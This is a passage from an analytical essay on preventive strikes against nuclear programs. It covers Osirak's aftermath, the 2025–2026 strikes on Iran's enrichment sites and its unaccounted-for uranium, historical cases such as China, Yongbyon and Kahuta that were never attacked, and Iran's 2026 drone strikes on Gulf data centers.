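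On 17 August 1981, analysts in the State Department's intelligence branch wrote that the raid had temporarily set back Iraq's research by limiting its access to materials and technical help, but might have heightened its interest in a bomb (quoted in The Independent, *Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor may have fuelled Saddam's nuclear*, 2021). They wrote this before Jafar's release and a decade before inspectors found the secret program, so they were not judging with hindsight. They also believed that Iraq had already been aiming for a weapons option before the raid.

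Jafar's release within three months of the raid is the strongest evidence that the raid changed Saddam's priorities. Jafar says Saddam attributed the release to Israel's attack rather than to the war with Iran, which was then a year old. Jafar is the only witness to much of this, but the timing of his release does not depend on his memory of the conversation.

The size of the program is harder to attribute to the raid. If the bombing alone had driven the expansion, Iraq would probably have made fast progress in the first few years, but it made little. France's refusal to rebuild Osirak also pushed Iraq toward enrichment. According to an account in Arms Control Wonk (2005), the secret enrichment effort of the mid-1980s resulted from both the destruction of the reactor and Iraq's failure to replace it. Had France rebuilt the reactor under the same safeguards, Iraq might have kept more of its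 scientists on a project that foreigners could monitor.

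## What the strikes did to Iran's nuclear program

The Israeli and American strikes of June 2025 appear to have wrecked most of Iran's known enrichment machinery. The highly enriched uranium probably survived, as did most of the people who know how to enrich it, but the IAEA can no longer say where the uranium is. Iran has not let inspectors return to any of the bombed plants, so outsiders must judge the damage from satellite images and secret intelligence. They have no captured records like those available to historians of Osirak, because Iran's government is still in power.

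### Damage to the enrichment plants

American officials published or leaked three estimates within two weeks of the American raid. The later entries in the table come from Iran International's *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (2025), CBS News' *U.N. nuclear watchdog chief says "a lot has survived"* (2026) and Free Press Journal's *Iran Has Not Rebuilt Nuclear Sites Hit By US-Israel Strikes* (2026).

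| Date | Source | Judgment | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 June 2025 | Defense Intelligence Agency (leaked) | Delay of a few months | Preliminary report, low confidence |
| 25 June 2025 | CIA Director John Ratcliffe | Key facilities destroyed, years to rebuild | A source or method he called historically reliable |
| 2 July 2025 | Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell | Delay of one to two years | Assessments inside the Pentagon |
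| September 2025 | Institute for Science and International Security | Nearly 22,000 centrifuges knocked out | IAEA reports |
| 18 March 2026 | Tulsi Gabbard, Director of National Intelligence | Program "obliterated", no effort to rebuild enrichment | American intelligence |
| 19 March 2026 | Rafael Grossi, head of the IAEA | Program rolled back considerably, but "a lot has survived" | IAEA monitoring without access to the bombed sites |
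| 27 October 2026 | Grossi | No sign of repair at the damaged facilities | IAEA monitoring without access to the bombed sites |

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) is part of the Pentagon, and its analysts had evidence from only the first days after the strikes. Trump had already called the sites obliterated, so officials who worked for him had a reason to publish a high estimate. Whoever leaked the DIA's low estimate may have wanted to embarrass him.

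The officials were also measuring different things. Ratcliffe was describing how long Iran would need to rebuild its plants. A government could build a single bomb without plants of that size, long before replacing everything it lost. Grossi told CBS News that he was "very skeptical" of estimates in days or months.

The Institute's count of centrifuges is more concrete, but it covers only the machines at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. The Institute concluded that those plants had "no identifiable route" to weapons-grade uranium. The count cannot rule out spare machines elsewhere. Inspectors last had access to Iran's centrifuge production and assembly workshops in February 2021, more than four years before the strikes, so the IAEA does not know how many centrifuges Iran has.

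Gabbard told the Senate in written testimony that the entrances to the bombed underground sites were buried and sealed with cement. She presented this as evidence that Iran had not tried to rebuild. But a government might also seal a tunnel to keep out raiders or to protect its contents from further bombing.

### The missing uranium

When Israel attacked on 13 June 2025, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). Inspectors had verified all but 8 kilograms of it. Among the nonproliferation treaty's members without nuclear weapons, only Iran has enriched uranium to this level.

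The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for one bomb. About 42 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent contains that much (25 ÷ 0.6), so Iran's stock would be enough for ten bombs. Enriching the whole stock to 90 percent would leave some of the uranium-235 in the waste. If the waste contained 20 percent uranium-235, Iran would have about 250 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium, enough for nine bombs by the same measure.

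Uranium enriched to 60 percent has already had most of the work needed to reach weapons grade, because nearly all of the uranium-238 has been removed. The IR-6, one of Iran's more advanced centrifuges, does about five separative work units (the standard measure of enrichment effort) a year. By a rough calculation, 175 IR-6s could turn 60 percent uranium into enough weapons-grade material for one bomb in about a month. Starting from natural uranium, the same machines would need about six years.

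The number of centrifuges destroyed is therefore a poor guide to how long Iran would need to build a first bomb. Starting from its stockpile, Iran could enrich enough uranium for one with fewer than 1 percent as many centrifuges as the Institute counted as lost. It would still have to convert the uranium to metal and build a working weapon. A cruder, heavier bomb might even be possible with 60 percent enriched uranium, which would require no centrifuges.

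Most of the stock is probably in tunnels at Isfahan, which the United States attacked in 2025 with cruise missiles rather than the penetrating bombs it dropped on Fordow. Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) cites an estimate by the Institute that 265 to 287 kilograms may be buried there, enough for six bombs. Up to 80 kilograms could be at Fordow, though nobody has independently confirmed this, and the rest may be at Natanz.

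Iran keeps most of the material as uranium hexafluoride in cylinders about the size of scuba tanks, so moving it would not take large vehicles. American intelligence agencies reportedly believe Iranians can still reach the Isfahan stock through a narrow opening, although the site is under constant surveillance. In February 2026 the IAEA told Iran that satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic around the entrance to the tunnels where Iran had stored its 60 percent uranium. The agency asked to check the stock, and Iran replied that the tunnels had been illegally attacked.

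The Osirak raid had also left Iraq's enriched fuel intact, and Syria kept tonnes of uranium after losing its reactor. Iran's material is far more dangerous than Syria's, which was natural uranium, of little use for a bomb without a reactor or a large enrichment plant. In March 2026 the Pentagon prepared options for Trump that included sending troops to seize the Iranian stock. Grossi thought removing the cylinders would be very challenging but not impossible.

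### Scientists and technicians

Israel killed at least eleven nuclear scientists in June 2025, and more people from the program died in 2026. In an assessment published in May 2026, the Institute found that the strikes had killed people central to Iran's nuclear ambitions, severely damaged critical facilities and greatly set back the country's ability to develop weapons, as described in *US, Israel Cripple Iran's Nuclear Weaponization Work, New Report Shows* (Vilches Arguello, 2026).

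These deaths probably slowed bomb design more than uranium enrichment. Few people have worked on nuclear explosives, but a country that ran thousands of centrifuges must have many technicians who can install and repair them. Grossi said in March 2026 that Iran still had the knowledge and industrial ability to enrich.

Ephraim Asculai, a researcher who spent more than four decades at Israel's atomic energy commission, went further, telling Israel National News that Iran had all the personnel and knowledge it needed to rebuild, and most or all of the equipment. His claim about equipment is hard to reconcile with the Institute's count of wrecked centrifuges, unless he meant the machinery for making new ones. His claim about people is more persuasive, and he had little reason to belittle an Israeli operation.

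### How inspectors lost access

Before June 2025, the IAEA inspected Iranian facilities almost every day, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026). The agency stopped inspections when Israel attacked that month, and by the end of June it had decided to withdraw its inspectors for their safety. On 2 July, Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

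Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, signed an agreement in Cairo on 9 September on how inspections would resume. It covered every declared facility, including the bombed ones, and required Iran to report what had happened to the uranium there. World Nuclear News' *Iran, IAEA agree to resume cooperation* explains that Iran would follow its own recently adopted procedures, which were to make inspections possible.

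Later that month, UN resolutions requiring Iran to stop enriching came back into force, although Iran disputes their validity. Iran declared the Cairo agreement void and formally ended it on 20 November, the day the IAEA's board passed a resolution demanding information about the uranium. Araghchi blamed the board, but the IAEA had reported eight days earlier that Iran had taken no steps to carry out the agreement, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, so the resolution cannot be why the agreement failed.

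By late February 2026, Iran had let IAEA inspectors into every declared facility that the attacks in the first war had missed, except for a power plant in the early stages of construction, according to the agency's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026). It kept them out of every facility that had been hit. After war resumed on 28 February, they visited only the Bushehr power reactor, which is of little use for making a bomb.

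Iran told the agency in February that it could cooperate further if the threat of attack were removed. Grossi answered that Iran's treaty obligations did not depend on whether it was under threat. In November, Iran, Russia and China jointly argued that full inspections could resume only once the attacks and threats had ended and Iran had credible guarantees against new ones (Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections* (2026)).

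Iran also accuses the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' authority as cover for their strikes. The IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations on 12 June 2025, and Israel attacked the next day. The second war began on 28 February 2026, a day after Grossi circulated a critical report. Both operations must have taken far longer than a day to prepare, so the IAEA's findings did not trigger them. But Iran's leaders can cite the timing as a reason not to readmit inspectors, who would also have to report where the surviving uranium is.

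Diplomatic pressure has not restored access. In June 2026 the board demanded urgent cooperation but did not refer Iran to the UN Security Council, as Ynet's *UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation* (2026) reports. In September it referred Iran to the Council for the first time in 20 years (Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*). The Council met on 27 October despite attempts by Russia and China to prevent it.

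On 13 November Grossi reported that the agency could still not verify the 440.9 kilograms, or another 8,599.6 kilograms of less enriched uranium. He wrote that it "is not able to conclude that there has been no diversion". He did not accuse Iran of moving the uranium to a weapons program, but the agency lacked the evidence to rule that out. The agency aims to detect within one month whether a state has diverted enough highly enriched uranium for a bomb, and by then it had been unable to verify Iran's uranium for 17 months.

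American intelligence may have gaps of its own. The State Department has offered a $20 million reward for information about Iran's nuclear work. Iran responded that the offer could tempt IAEA inspectors to spy for the United States.

### Work at Isfahan, Pickaxe Mountain and Parchin

Iran told the IAEA on 12 June 2025 that it had a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the Israeli attack forced them to cancel. The agency has never seen the plant and does not know exactly where it is, whether it contains uranium or whether it has ever operated. In November 2026 the agency said it was "increasingly concerned" that Iran had not let inspectors examine the plant or see its designs, according to CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

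Diplomats believe the plant is in the Isfahan tunnels. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* (2025) reaches the same conclusion and adds that the complex suffered heavy damage. If the plant contains working centrifuges, Iran may have them in the same mountain as highly enriched uranium, but if Iran had only begun to prepare the halls, there may be nothing there to restart. The inspection planned for 13 June would probably have shown which was the case.

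Grossi told the Security Council in October that the IAEA had seen no work to repair or rebuild any facility damaged in 2025 or 2026. But The Jerusalem Post's *Iran attempting to restore nuclear sites damaged in war* describes satellite images, published by CNN in July, of work at two other sites that the attackers had bombed. One was Parchin, a military complex near Tehran where the IAEA has long suspected that Iran once tested explosives for a nuclear weapon. Iran had covered the bomb holes there, and concrete mixers stood nearby, perhaps to seal them. The other was Pickaxe Mountain, a tunnel complex beside the Natanz plants, where construction vehicles were moving in and out.

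Grossi and CNN can both be right. Neither Parchin nor Pickaxe Mountain is among the 22 nuclear facilities Iran has declared to the IAEA, and CNN also saw no restoration at Isfahan, Fordow or Natanz. Iran may be leaving its old plants in ruins while it works elsewhere, as Iraq did after the Osirak raid.

Pickaxe Mountain is the most obvious candidate for a replacement. Iran has linked the complex to its enrichment program, and the Institute thinks Iran could use it for anything from making centrifuge parts to enriching uranium. Construction vehicles do not show that Iran has installed any machines, but the work may have violated a short-lived memorandum with the United States that required Iran to leave its nuclear sites as they were. Trump declared the memorandum over in July.

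Iran is also digging at a new site called Behjatabad, midway between Pickaxe Mountain and Isfahan. According to The Times of Israel's *Iran said racing to build underground facility between key nuclear sites* (2026), the Institute saw the first signs of construction in mid-December 2025, a road to a tunnel system in January and signs of a second tunnel in June. The Institute finds the speed unusual and cannot rule out a nuclear purpose, but it does not know what the site is for. Iran has many buried military facilities, so the construction is weak evidence of a secret enrichment plant.

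Mohammad Eslami, Iran's nuclear chief, said in November 2026 that Iran had put nuclear sites underground because the United States and Israel threatened to attack them (The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026)). His explanation is self-serving, since secrecy is another reason to dig, but Iran did learn from Fordow that Israel's bombs could not reach a deep plant.

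### How the 2026 war complicates the evidence

The effects of the June 2025 strikes are easiest to see in the eight months between the ceasefire and the next war. Iranian officials said during that time that the country was no longer enriching uranium. Grossi later said the IAEA had seen no "major activity" to rebuild enrichment capacity before the second war, and Gabbard testified similarly. But the agency saw unexplained activity at Natanz and Fordow, in addition to the vehicles at Isfahan. The digging at Behjatabad also began during those months.

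Eight months is too short to test most of the official estimates. The Pentagon's one to two years would have ended between the summer of 2026 and the summer of 2027. The DIA's few months had passed and Iran had not visibly resumed enrichment, but this doesn't show that the agency underestimated the setback. The DIA was estimating what Iran would be able to do, and Iran may have been able to restart but decided not to because it expected another attack or hoped for a deal.

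American and Iranian officials held indirect talks in Geneva on 17 and 26 February and planned technical discussions in Vienna for the following week. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February. Trump said that a main aim of the new war was to deny Iran a nuclear weapon, which is hard to reconcile with his claim that the 2025 strikes had obliterated its nuclear program.

The new attacks did further damage. In March, satellite images showed damage to the entrance buildings of the main underground plant at Natanz and severe damage to the heavy water plant at Khondab. Iran also reported attacks on the Bushehr site, and the IAEA confirmed damage to a structure about 350 meters from the reactor. If Iran is not enriching uranium at the end of 2026, no one will be able to tell how much of that is due to the 2025 strikes.

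The IAEA cannot separate the two either. Its first report after the second war began made no major changes to its assessment, according to The Algemeiner's *First IAEA Report on Iran’s Nuclear Program Since February Shows Little Change* (2026). The agency had no access to the sites and could not have measured the damage, so the lack of major changes does not show that the war did little.

Iran's motives have also changed for reasons other than the 2025 strikes. The second war killed Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, the supreme leader, who had long said that Islam forbids nuclear weapons. His son Mojtaba succeeded him. If Iran now decides to build a bomb, the new leader and the losses of 2026 may explain the decision better than the raid on Fordow.

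### Delay or a more determined effort

Without the strikes, Iran would probably have a much larger stock of highly enriched uranium by now. In November 2024, Iran announced that it would quadruple its monthly production of 60 percent uranium in retaliation for an earlier resolution by the IAEA's board, according to the Arms Control Association's *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?*. In *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report*, published that month, Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso (2024) judged that Iran could make more weapons-grade uranium than in August. The strikes ended production at the known plants, and no evidence has emerged of production anywhere else. Asculai thinks the military damage may delay the program by only two or three more years, but even that is substantial for a program that was growing so quickly.

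However, Iran has also responded to pressure by expanding its program, and after two wars it has more reason to want a deterrent. Al-Monitor's *Could Iran’s nuclear ambitions harden as war escalates?* (2026) argues that Iran's case for building a weapon may be growing. Iran is also much better placed to pursue one secretly than Iraq was in 1981. Iraq had to learn enrichment almost from nothing, whereas Iran has run thousands of centrifuges and may still have enough uranium enriched to 60 percent for ten bombs.

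A stronger motive does not prove that Iran has begun to build a bomb, and a secret attempt would be risky. Iranian crews would have to take the cylinders out of closely watched tunnels, or assemble a centrifuge plant inside the tunnels, while American and Israeli intelligence agencies looked for a reason to attack again. The two governments found and killed many of Iran's senior officials in their homes and offices, so Iran's leaders cannot be confident that they could keep such a project secret.

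The length of the delay therefore depends on Iran's goal. Iran would probably need years to restore enrichment to its former scale, and by that measure the strikes achieved a great deal. The delay to a first bomb could be much shorter, perhaps less than a year if Iran can reach its uranium and has a few hundred centrifuges and a workable weapon design. If it can't reach the uranium, the delay could be indefinite. Before June 2025, inspectors could have ruled out some of these possibilities.

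Any delay may also depend on whether the attackers are willing to strike repeatedly. On 4 December 2026 Trump said it would "make sense" for Israel to resume bombing once it had a new government (CBS News' *Live Updates*). Each new round could destroy what Iran had rebuilt but would also give Iran another reason to keep inspectors out.

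## Why some isolated nuclear sites were never attacked

Governments bombed nearly every site discussed so far. An analyst who looks only at bombed sites cannot tell whether isolation made an attack more likely, however remote the sites were, because they were selected for having been attacked.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that governments have bombed ten nuclear sites and that eight of them were far from any city. That count alone doesn't show that remote sites were at greater risk. If eight in ten of the unbombed sites were also remote, remote sites were no more likely to be bombed than others. This is quite plausible, because planners prefer to build reactors in thinly populated areas. If only four in ten of the unbombed sites were remote, then remote sites were bombed at a higher rate, though something else, such as secrecy, might explain both their isolation and the attacks.

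Algeria had a reactor that looked much like Al Kibar. It built the reactor with Chinese help at Ain Oussera, on a sparsely populated plateau south of Algiers, and kept it secret until American intelligence found it in 1991. Israel did not attack it. Fuhrmann argues in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* that this was partly because the two countries had not fought a major war, which made an Algerian bomb less threatening to Israel. Algeria was also much farther away than Syria, and it accepted IAEA inspections in 1992.

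Sites that governments seriously considered bombing but did not are useful additional cases, but the historical record of them is skewed too. If a government immediately rejects a target because bombing it would poison a city, no plan reaches a minister and historians have no record to find. The known cases therefore probably understate how often fear of civilian harm prevents a strike.

### What the statistical studies measured

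Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, collected the known cases from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a state without nuclear weapons. They counted a state as having seriously considered an attack if a leader or cabinet-level official authorized one that never happened, asked another country to help with one, or argued for one in private deliberations. They then compared pairs of states, year by year, to see what distinguished the pairs in which one state attacked or seriously considered attacking the other's facilities.

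"Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace" (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) found that three things made a nuclear program more likely to become a target: past violent conflict between the two states, a highly autocratic government in the state with the program, and foreign policies that were far apart. Autocracy was linked mainly to governments considering a strike. They typically carried one out only if there was also a history of violent conflict.

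The estimated coefficient for past conflict was 2.845 with a standard error of 1.006, so it was nearly three standard errors from zero. In 2020, other researchers reran the analysis with Fuhrmann and Kreps's data and code and got the same figure. Their rerun confirmed the arithmetic but did not test the choice of variables.

In a 2009 draft, Fuhrmann and Kreps wrote that their results challenge the idea that fear of retaliation or international condemnation deters attackers. They do not report testing the effect of a site's distance from a city or the number of civilians a strike would kill. Their study compares pairs of states, which is poorly suited to testing either factor because a country can have one reactor beside its capital and another in a desert.

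A companion study in 2011 assessed how far 16 attacks from 1942 to 2007 had delayed the target's progress toward a bomb, separating peacetime attacks from wartime ones. The peacetime attacks caused modest delays. The wartime attacks were less effective, because bombs missed or the attackers did not know where the important buildings were. The strikes that worked came long before the target was close to a weapon, which is also when international law gives an attacker the least support.

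In the second study, *Military Strikes against Iran’s Nuclear Facilities*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012) explain that Israel could destroy the Iraqi and Syrian programs' main facilities because each country had concentrated them in one place. Location here means the facilities' distance from one another, which affects how many targets an attacker must hit, rather than their distance from people.

The same article judged an attack on Iran less likely than press coverage implied, partly because neither Israel nor the United States had fought an open war with Iran. Israel and Iran exchanged direct fire twice in 2024, and Israel bombed Iran's enrichment plants in 2025. The forecast did not hold up, but the bombing came after direct fighting, which fits the finding about past conflict.

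### China, 1963 and 1964

President John F. Kennedy talked of sending an "anonymous airplane" to destroy China's nuclear facilities. Burr and Richelson (2000), in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, use declassified documents to show that his administration also sounded out the Soviet Union about joint action, discussed commando raids with Taiwan and, in July 1963, asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff to plan a conventional air attack.

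China's nuclear sites were all far from the United States and its bases, but some were near Chinese cities. The test site at Lop Nur was in the western desert, while the enrichment plant at Lanzhou and a suspected plutonium reactor at Baotou were near large industrial cities. The sites were so far inland that American U-2 spy planes had difficulty even photographing them from the available bases. Kennedy asked Taiwan's security chief, Chiang Ching-kuo, whether aircraft could carry 300 to 500 commandos as far as Baotou without China shooting them down.

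The Joint Chiefs finished their plan in December 1963, after Kennedy's assassination. It required so many flights that they suggested studying a nuclear attack on the same targets, which makes it unlikely that concern for Chinese civilians held them back.

There is one sign that fallout mattered. In the autumn of 1963, a U-2 from Taiwan tried and failed to photograph Baotou with an infrared camera. The Americans wanted to know whether the reactor was "hot," which would have put it off limits to attack. Begin's government announced much the same rule 18 years later. Burr and Richelson appear to rely on a later interview with a CIA official for the U-2 account, so the evidence for it is thinner than for the air plan.

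The flight was meant to find a plutonium reactor at Baotou, but the plant there made a uranium compound used in enrichment. China's plutonium reactor was under construction at Jiuquan. American analysts expected the first Chinese bomb to use plutonium and thought the Lanzhou enrichment plant was unfinished, although it had produced its first satisfactory highly enriched uranium by mid-January 1964.

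Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, set out the arguments in a secret study that April. Destroying China's program would remove India's immediate reason to build a bomb and might keep Japan from wanting one. But the United States might not know all the targets, and China would probably rebuild underground with stronger air defenses, so an attack would delay the program by perhaps four or five years. China might also retaliate against Taiwan or American bases in East Asia. Burr and Richelson do not mention Chinese civilian deaths among the drawbacks they report from the study, although much of its text was still classified when they wrote.

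Johnson also considered bombing the sites as part of a limited war if China intervened in Laos or Vietnam, which world opinion might accept more readily. But he warned that large bomber raids so deep inside the country could look to Beijing or Moscow like the start of an all-out attack. The sites' distance from the coast would have raised *w*, the deaths from whatever a strike set off, because the attacker had to send a large force across much of China to reach them.

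The United States had several reasons not to attack China's nuclear sites. Robert Johnson had argued in an earlier study that a small Chinese arsenal would not change the balance of power in Asia, which made the risk harder to justify. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had shown no interest in joint action. President Lyndon Johnson was running for election in 1964 and wanted to avoid a confrontation. China tested its first bomb on 16 October that year.

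### Yongbyon, 1994

North Korea's plutonium reactor at Yongbyon is about 90 kilometers north of Pyongyang, although two smaller cities, Kaechon and Anju, are within about 20 kilometers. The reactor had been running since 1986, so it was already too late to bomb by the rule Israel followed at Osirak and Al Kibar, which was to strike before a reactor started operating.

In 1994 the Pentagon planned an attack on North Korea's nuclear complex at Yongbyon. North Korea was refusing the inspections that the IAEA wanted, and that spring it removed the reactor's spent fuel, which contained enough plutonium for several bombs. William Perry, the defense secretary, and Ashton Carter, one of his senior officials, later wrote that they had been highly confident of destroying the complex without releasing radioactivity into the air. They were defending their own plan, and the spent fuel in its cooling pool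 would have made a careless strike dangerous, but they evidently did not regard fallout as the obstacle.

The obstacle to a strike was the risk to Seoul, a city of more than ten million people roughly 50 kilometers from the border and within range of North Korean artillery. According to the journalist Don Oberdorfer's history *The Two Koreas*, military leaders told President Bill Clinton in May 1994 that a war could kill or wound 52,000 American and 490,000 South Korean troops in its first 90 days. Civilian casualties would be additional.

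These figures were for a war however it began, and a strike might not have started one. But even if the chance of war was only one in ten, the expected toll of a strike would have been about 54,000 military casualties (0.1 × 542,000), compared with few or none from radiation if Perry and Carter were right. Moving the reactor to an empty valley would have barely changed that total, because most of the people at risk lived in South Korea.

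Force remained an option despite the danger. Perry later said, in a remark quoted by Fuhrmann, that the administration had been "prepared to risk a war to stop" the program. South Korea had considered raiding Yongbyon as early as 1991. In June 1994, the United States was preparing sanctions and troop reinforcements when former President Jimmy Carter visited Pyongyang and obtained an offer to freeze the program. The United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework that October, so Clinton never had to choose between a strike and a North Korean bomb. North Korea tested a bomb in 2006, after the agreement had collapsed.

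### Kahuta in the 1980s

Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta is about 30 kilometers from both Islamabad, the capital, and Rawalpindi, where the army has its headquarters. It was no more isolated than Fordow. An attack would have posed the same kind of chemical hazard as the later attack on Natanz. No Indian estimate of the civilian harm seems to be public.

Fuhrmann writes that India's prime minister, Indira Gandhi, sought to destroy Kahuta with Israeli help in 1982 and again in 1984, as did her son and successor, Rajiv, in 1986 and 1987. Indira approved plans for a strike, but India called it off at the last minute. One reason was fear that "the international community would condemn us", in the words of an Indian account. Fuhrmann thinks a strike might well have led to war.

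India had to worry about its own nuclear sites, which Pakistani officials considered attacking during the crisis of 1984. By one account, the head of Pakistan's atomic energy commission had already warned his Indian counterpart that if India bombed Kahuta, Pakistan would bomb Trombay, India's main nuclear research center. Trombay had a running reactor and was on the edge of Bombay, a city of more than eight million people.

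If that warning influenced India, the risk of a retaliatory strike on the reactor at Bombay helped protect Kahuta. Bombing a running reactor beside a large city could do more harm than bombing a hall of centrifuges. In December 1988 India and Pakistan agreed not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and Pakistan tested its first bombs ten years later.

### Attacks near cities and on reactors that had run

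During the 1991 Gulf War, the United States bombed Tuwaitha, the research center near Baghdad where Israel had destroyed the Osirak reactor. Two smaller research reactors there had been running. On 23 January, General Colin Powell, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, announced that both were "gone". David Rodman, a writer on Israeli military history, notes that this was the first time an attacker had treated operating reactors as fair targets.

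The two reactors were much less hazardous than a running Osirak would have been, which Begin's government had ruled out bombing. The larger one produced about 5 megawatts of heat, while Osirak was designed for 40. The stock of short-lived fission products depends mainly on a reactor's power, so the larger reactor would have held about one-eighth as much as Osirak. It is unclear whether either reactor was still running when it was bombed. There is no record of serious contamination in Baghdad.

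The attack therefore shows that the United States would bomb reactors that had been running near a capital, but not that it would accept heavy fallout. The war also removed much of the usual risk of retaliation. Iraq was already fighting an American-led coalition and firing missiles at Israel, so destroying two more buildings was unlikely to provoke anything worse. Iraq itself fired at the reactor at Dimona, Israel's nuclear center in the Negev desert, but missed by a wide margin. Rodman believes that Israel had shut the reactor down for the war.

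Being on the outskirts of Baghdad evidently did not protect the uranium enrichment site at Zaafaraniyah from attack. The US Navy fired cruise missiles at it in January 1993, when the Gulf War was over but Iraq was resisting UN inspections. According to Fuhrmann, the attack significantly reduced Iraq's capacity for electromagnetic separation. One missile went astray and hit a hotel in the city, killing two people.

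Iraqi aircraft struck Iran's Bushehr power plant at least seven times between 1984 and 1988, although it was less than 20 kilometers from the city of Bushehr. The raids are a weaker test than they first appear of whether the risk of a radiation release deters attacks, because the plant was unfinished and its reactors had no fuel. Iran warned that the raids could release radioactive material, and the head of the IAEA answered that the material there was not a significant hazard to the public. Iran reported ten deaths from the raids in November 1987, and a West German nuclear specialist was among the dead that month.

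Iraq bombed Bushehr as part of a wider campaign against Iranian industry, and Iran was already retaliating against Iraqi targets. These facts are enough to explain Iraq's decision without considering the plant's location or unfinished state.

In February 1944, saboteurs sank the Norwegian ferry *Hydro*, which was carrying heavy water bound for Germany's reactor research. They knew that passengers would drown, and chose a Sunday sailing because fewer people would be aboard. Fourteen Norwegian civilians died. As with the Sunday raid on Osirak, concern for bystanders affected the timing of the attack but did not prevent it.

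### Comparing the cases

The table compares these cases with the strikes on Iraq, Syria and Iran. Its ratings are rough, and most are inferences from the circumstances because few planners published estimates.

| Case | Expected harm at the site | Feared retaliation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, 1963–64 | Uncertain: two sites near cities, one thought to have a reactor | High: Taiwan, American bases, possible Soviet involvement | No attack |
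| Osirak, 1981 | Low until the reactor started | Low: Iraq was at war with Iran | Attack before start-up |
| Kahuta, 1982–87 | Low to moderate: chemical hazard, cities 30 km away | High: war, raids on Indian nuclear sites | No attack |
| Bushehr, 1984–88 | Low to moderate: no fuel, but workers on site | Little beyond the existing war | At least seven attacks |
| Tuwaitha, 1991 | Moderate: small reactors that had run, near Baghdad | Little beyond the existing war | Attack |
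| Yongbyon, 1994 | Low, according to the planners | Very high: war, with Seoul in range | No attack |
| Al Kibar, 2007 | Low: no fuel in the reactor | Moderate: Syrian missiles, Hezbollah | Attack before start-up |
| Iran's enrichment sites, 2025 | Low: mainly a chemical hazard | Moderate: missiles at Israel and American bases | Attack |

Low expected harm was not enough to bring about an attack. Yongbyon is the clearest example. Israel also did not bomb the Osirak reactor in the autumn of 1980, when it was idle.

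Attackers did not need a site to be far from people, as the strikes on Tuwaitha and Zaafaraniyah show, but no attacker in the table is known to have expected mass deaths from fallout and gone ahead. *Nuclear Facilities as Targets of Military Attack* (Dolzikova, 2025), a study prompted by Russia's occupation of Ukrainian nuclear plants, examines why armies use force against such places. The occupation shows that a state will fight at a large power reactor. However, Russia wanted to hold the plant at Zaporizhzhia, and an army has good reason not to wreck a reactor that its own soldiers occupy. The record is consistent with fear of fallout preventing strikes above some threshold of expected harm and having much less influence below it.

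The risk of retaliation better distinguishes the sites that were attacked from those that were not. In all three cases that ended without an attack, leaders had reason to fear a major war, while the attackers mostly faced an enemy that was weak, distracted or already fighting them. The pattern is suggestive, but with only eight cases it could be partly due to chance, and people who know that a government backed down can more easily rate the danger it faced as high. Officials may also prefer to remember avoiding a war rather than doubting their intelligence reports or their bombs.

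It also appears to contradict Fuhrmann and Kreps's finding that retaliation does not deter. Part of the conflict comes from their use of serious consideration of a strike as an outcome. By that measure, Kennedy's planning against China counts as evidence that a powerful enemy failed to deter him, even though no attack followed. A history of war also makes a rival's bomb more frightening and the rival more likely to fight back, and these two effects are hard to separate in a sample with so few attacks. Fuhrmann himself writes that the likely military consequences helped keep the United States from bombing China and North Korea.

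The war of June 2025 is closer to a controlled comparison, because one attacker chose among several sites in the same country. Israel bombed the Isfahan complex but spared the running research reactor in Tehran. Both sites were near many people, but bombing the reactor could have spread more radioactive material.

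## How a data center compares with a nuclear site as a target

On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Iranian Shahed drones hit two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates, and a strike near a third data center, in Bahrain, damaged it. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary from a London defense think tank, describes this as the first attack with physical weapons on the public cloud, the rented computing that many companies and governments use to run their services.

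The strikes damaged equipment and cut the power, and the fire-suppression systems caused water damage. People in the UAE could not use some banking and food-delivery apps, and Just Security found the Emirati sites still disrupted on 11 March. Amazon urged customers to move their work to other regions. According to Mint's *Decoded*, Amazon said in September that it was "unable to restore access to the resources and data" held only at two of the sites, although most customers had restarted elsewhere from backups. *Iran Drone Strikes on Amazon Data Centers Are Permanently Deleting Customer Data* (Tangermann, 2026) treats the loss as permanent. None of these accounts mentions a death at the three sites.

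Iranian state television claimed that Iran attacked the data centers to identify their role in supporting enemy forces. Analysts at RUSI think Iran probably did not know whether American or Israeli forces used these buildings. They suggest that Iran wanted to scare investors away from the Gulf, warn companies that work for the American military, and disrupt daily life. Afterwards an Iranian news agency published a list of "legitimate targets" that included Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. Iran later threatened the Stargate campus in Abu Dhabi, a very large AI site that OpenAI and its partners are building. An American or Israeli strike hit a data center in Tehran belonging to Sepah Bank, a state bank with ties to Iran's armed forces.

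### Attacks in Ukraine and Russia

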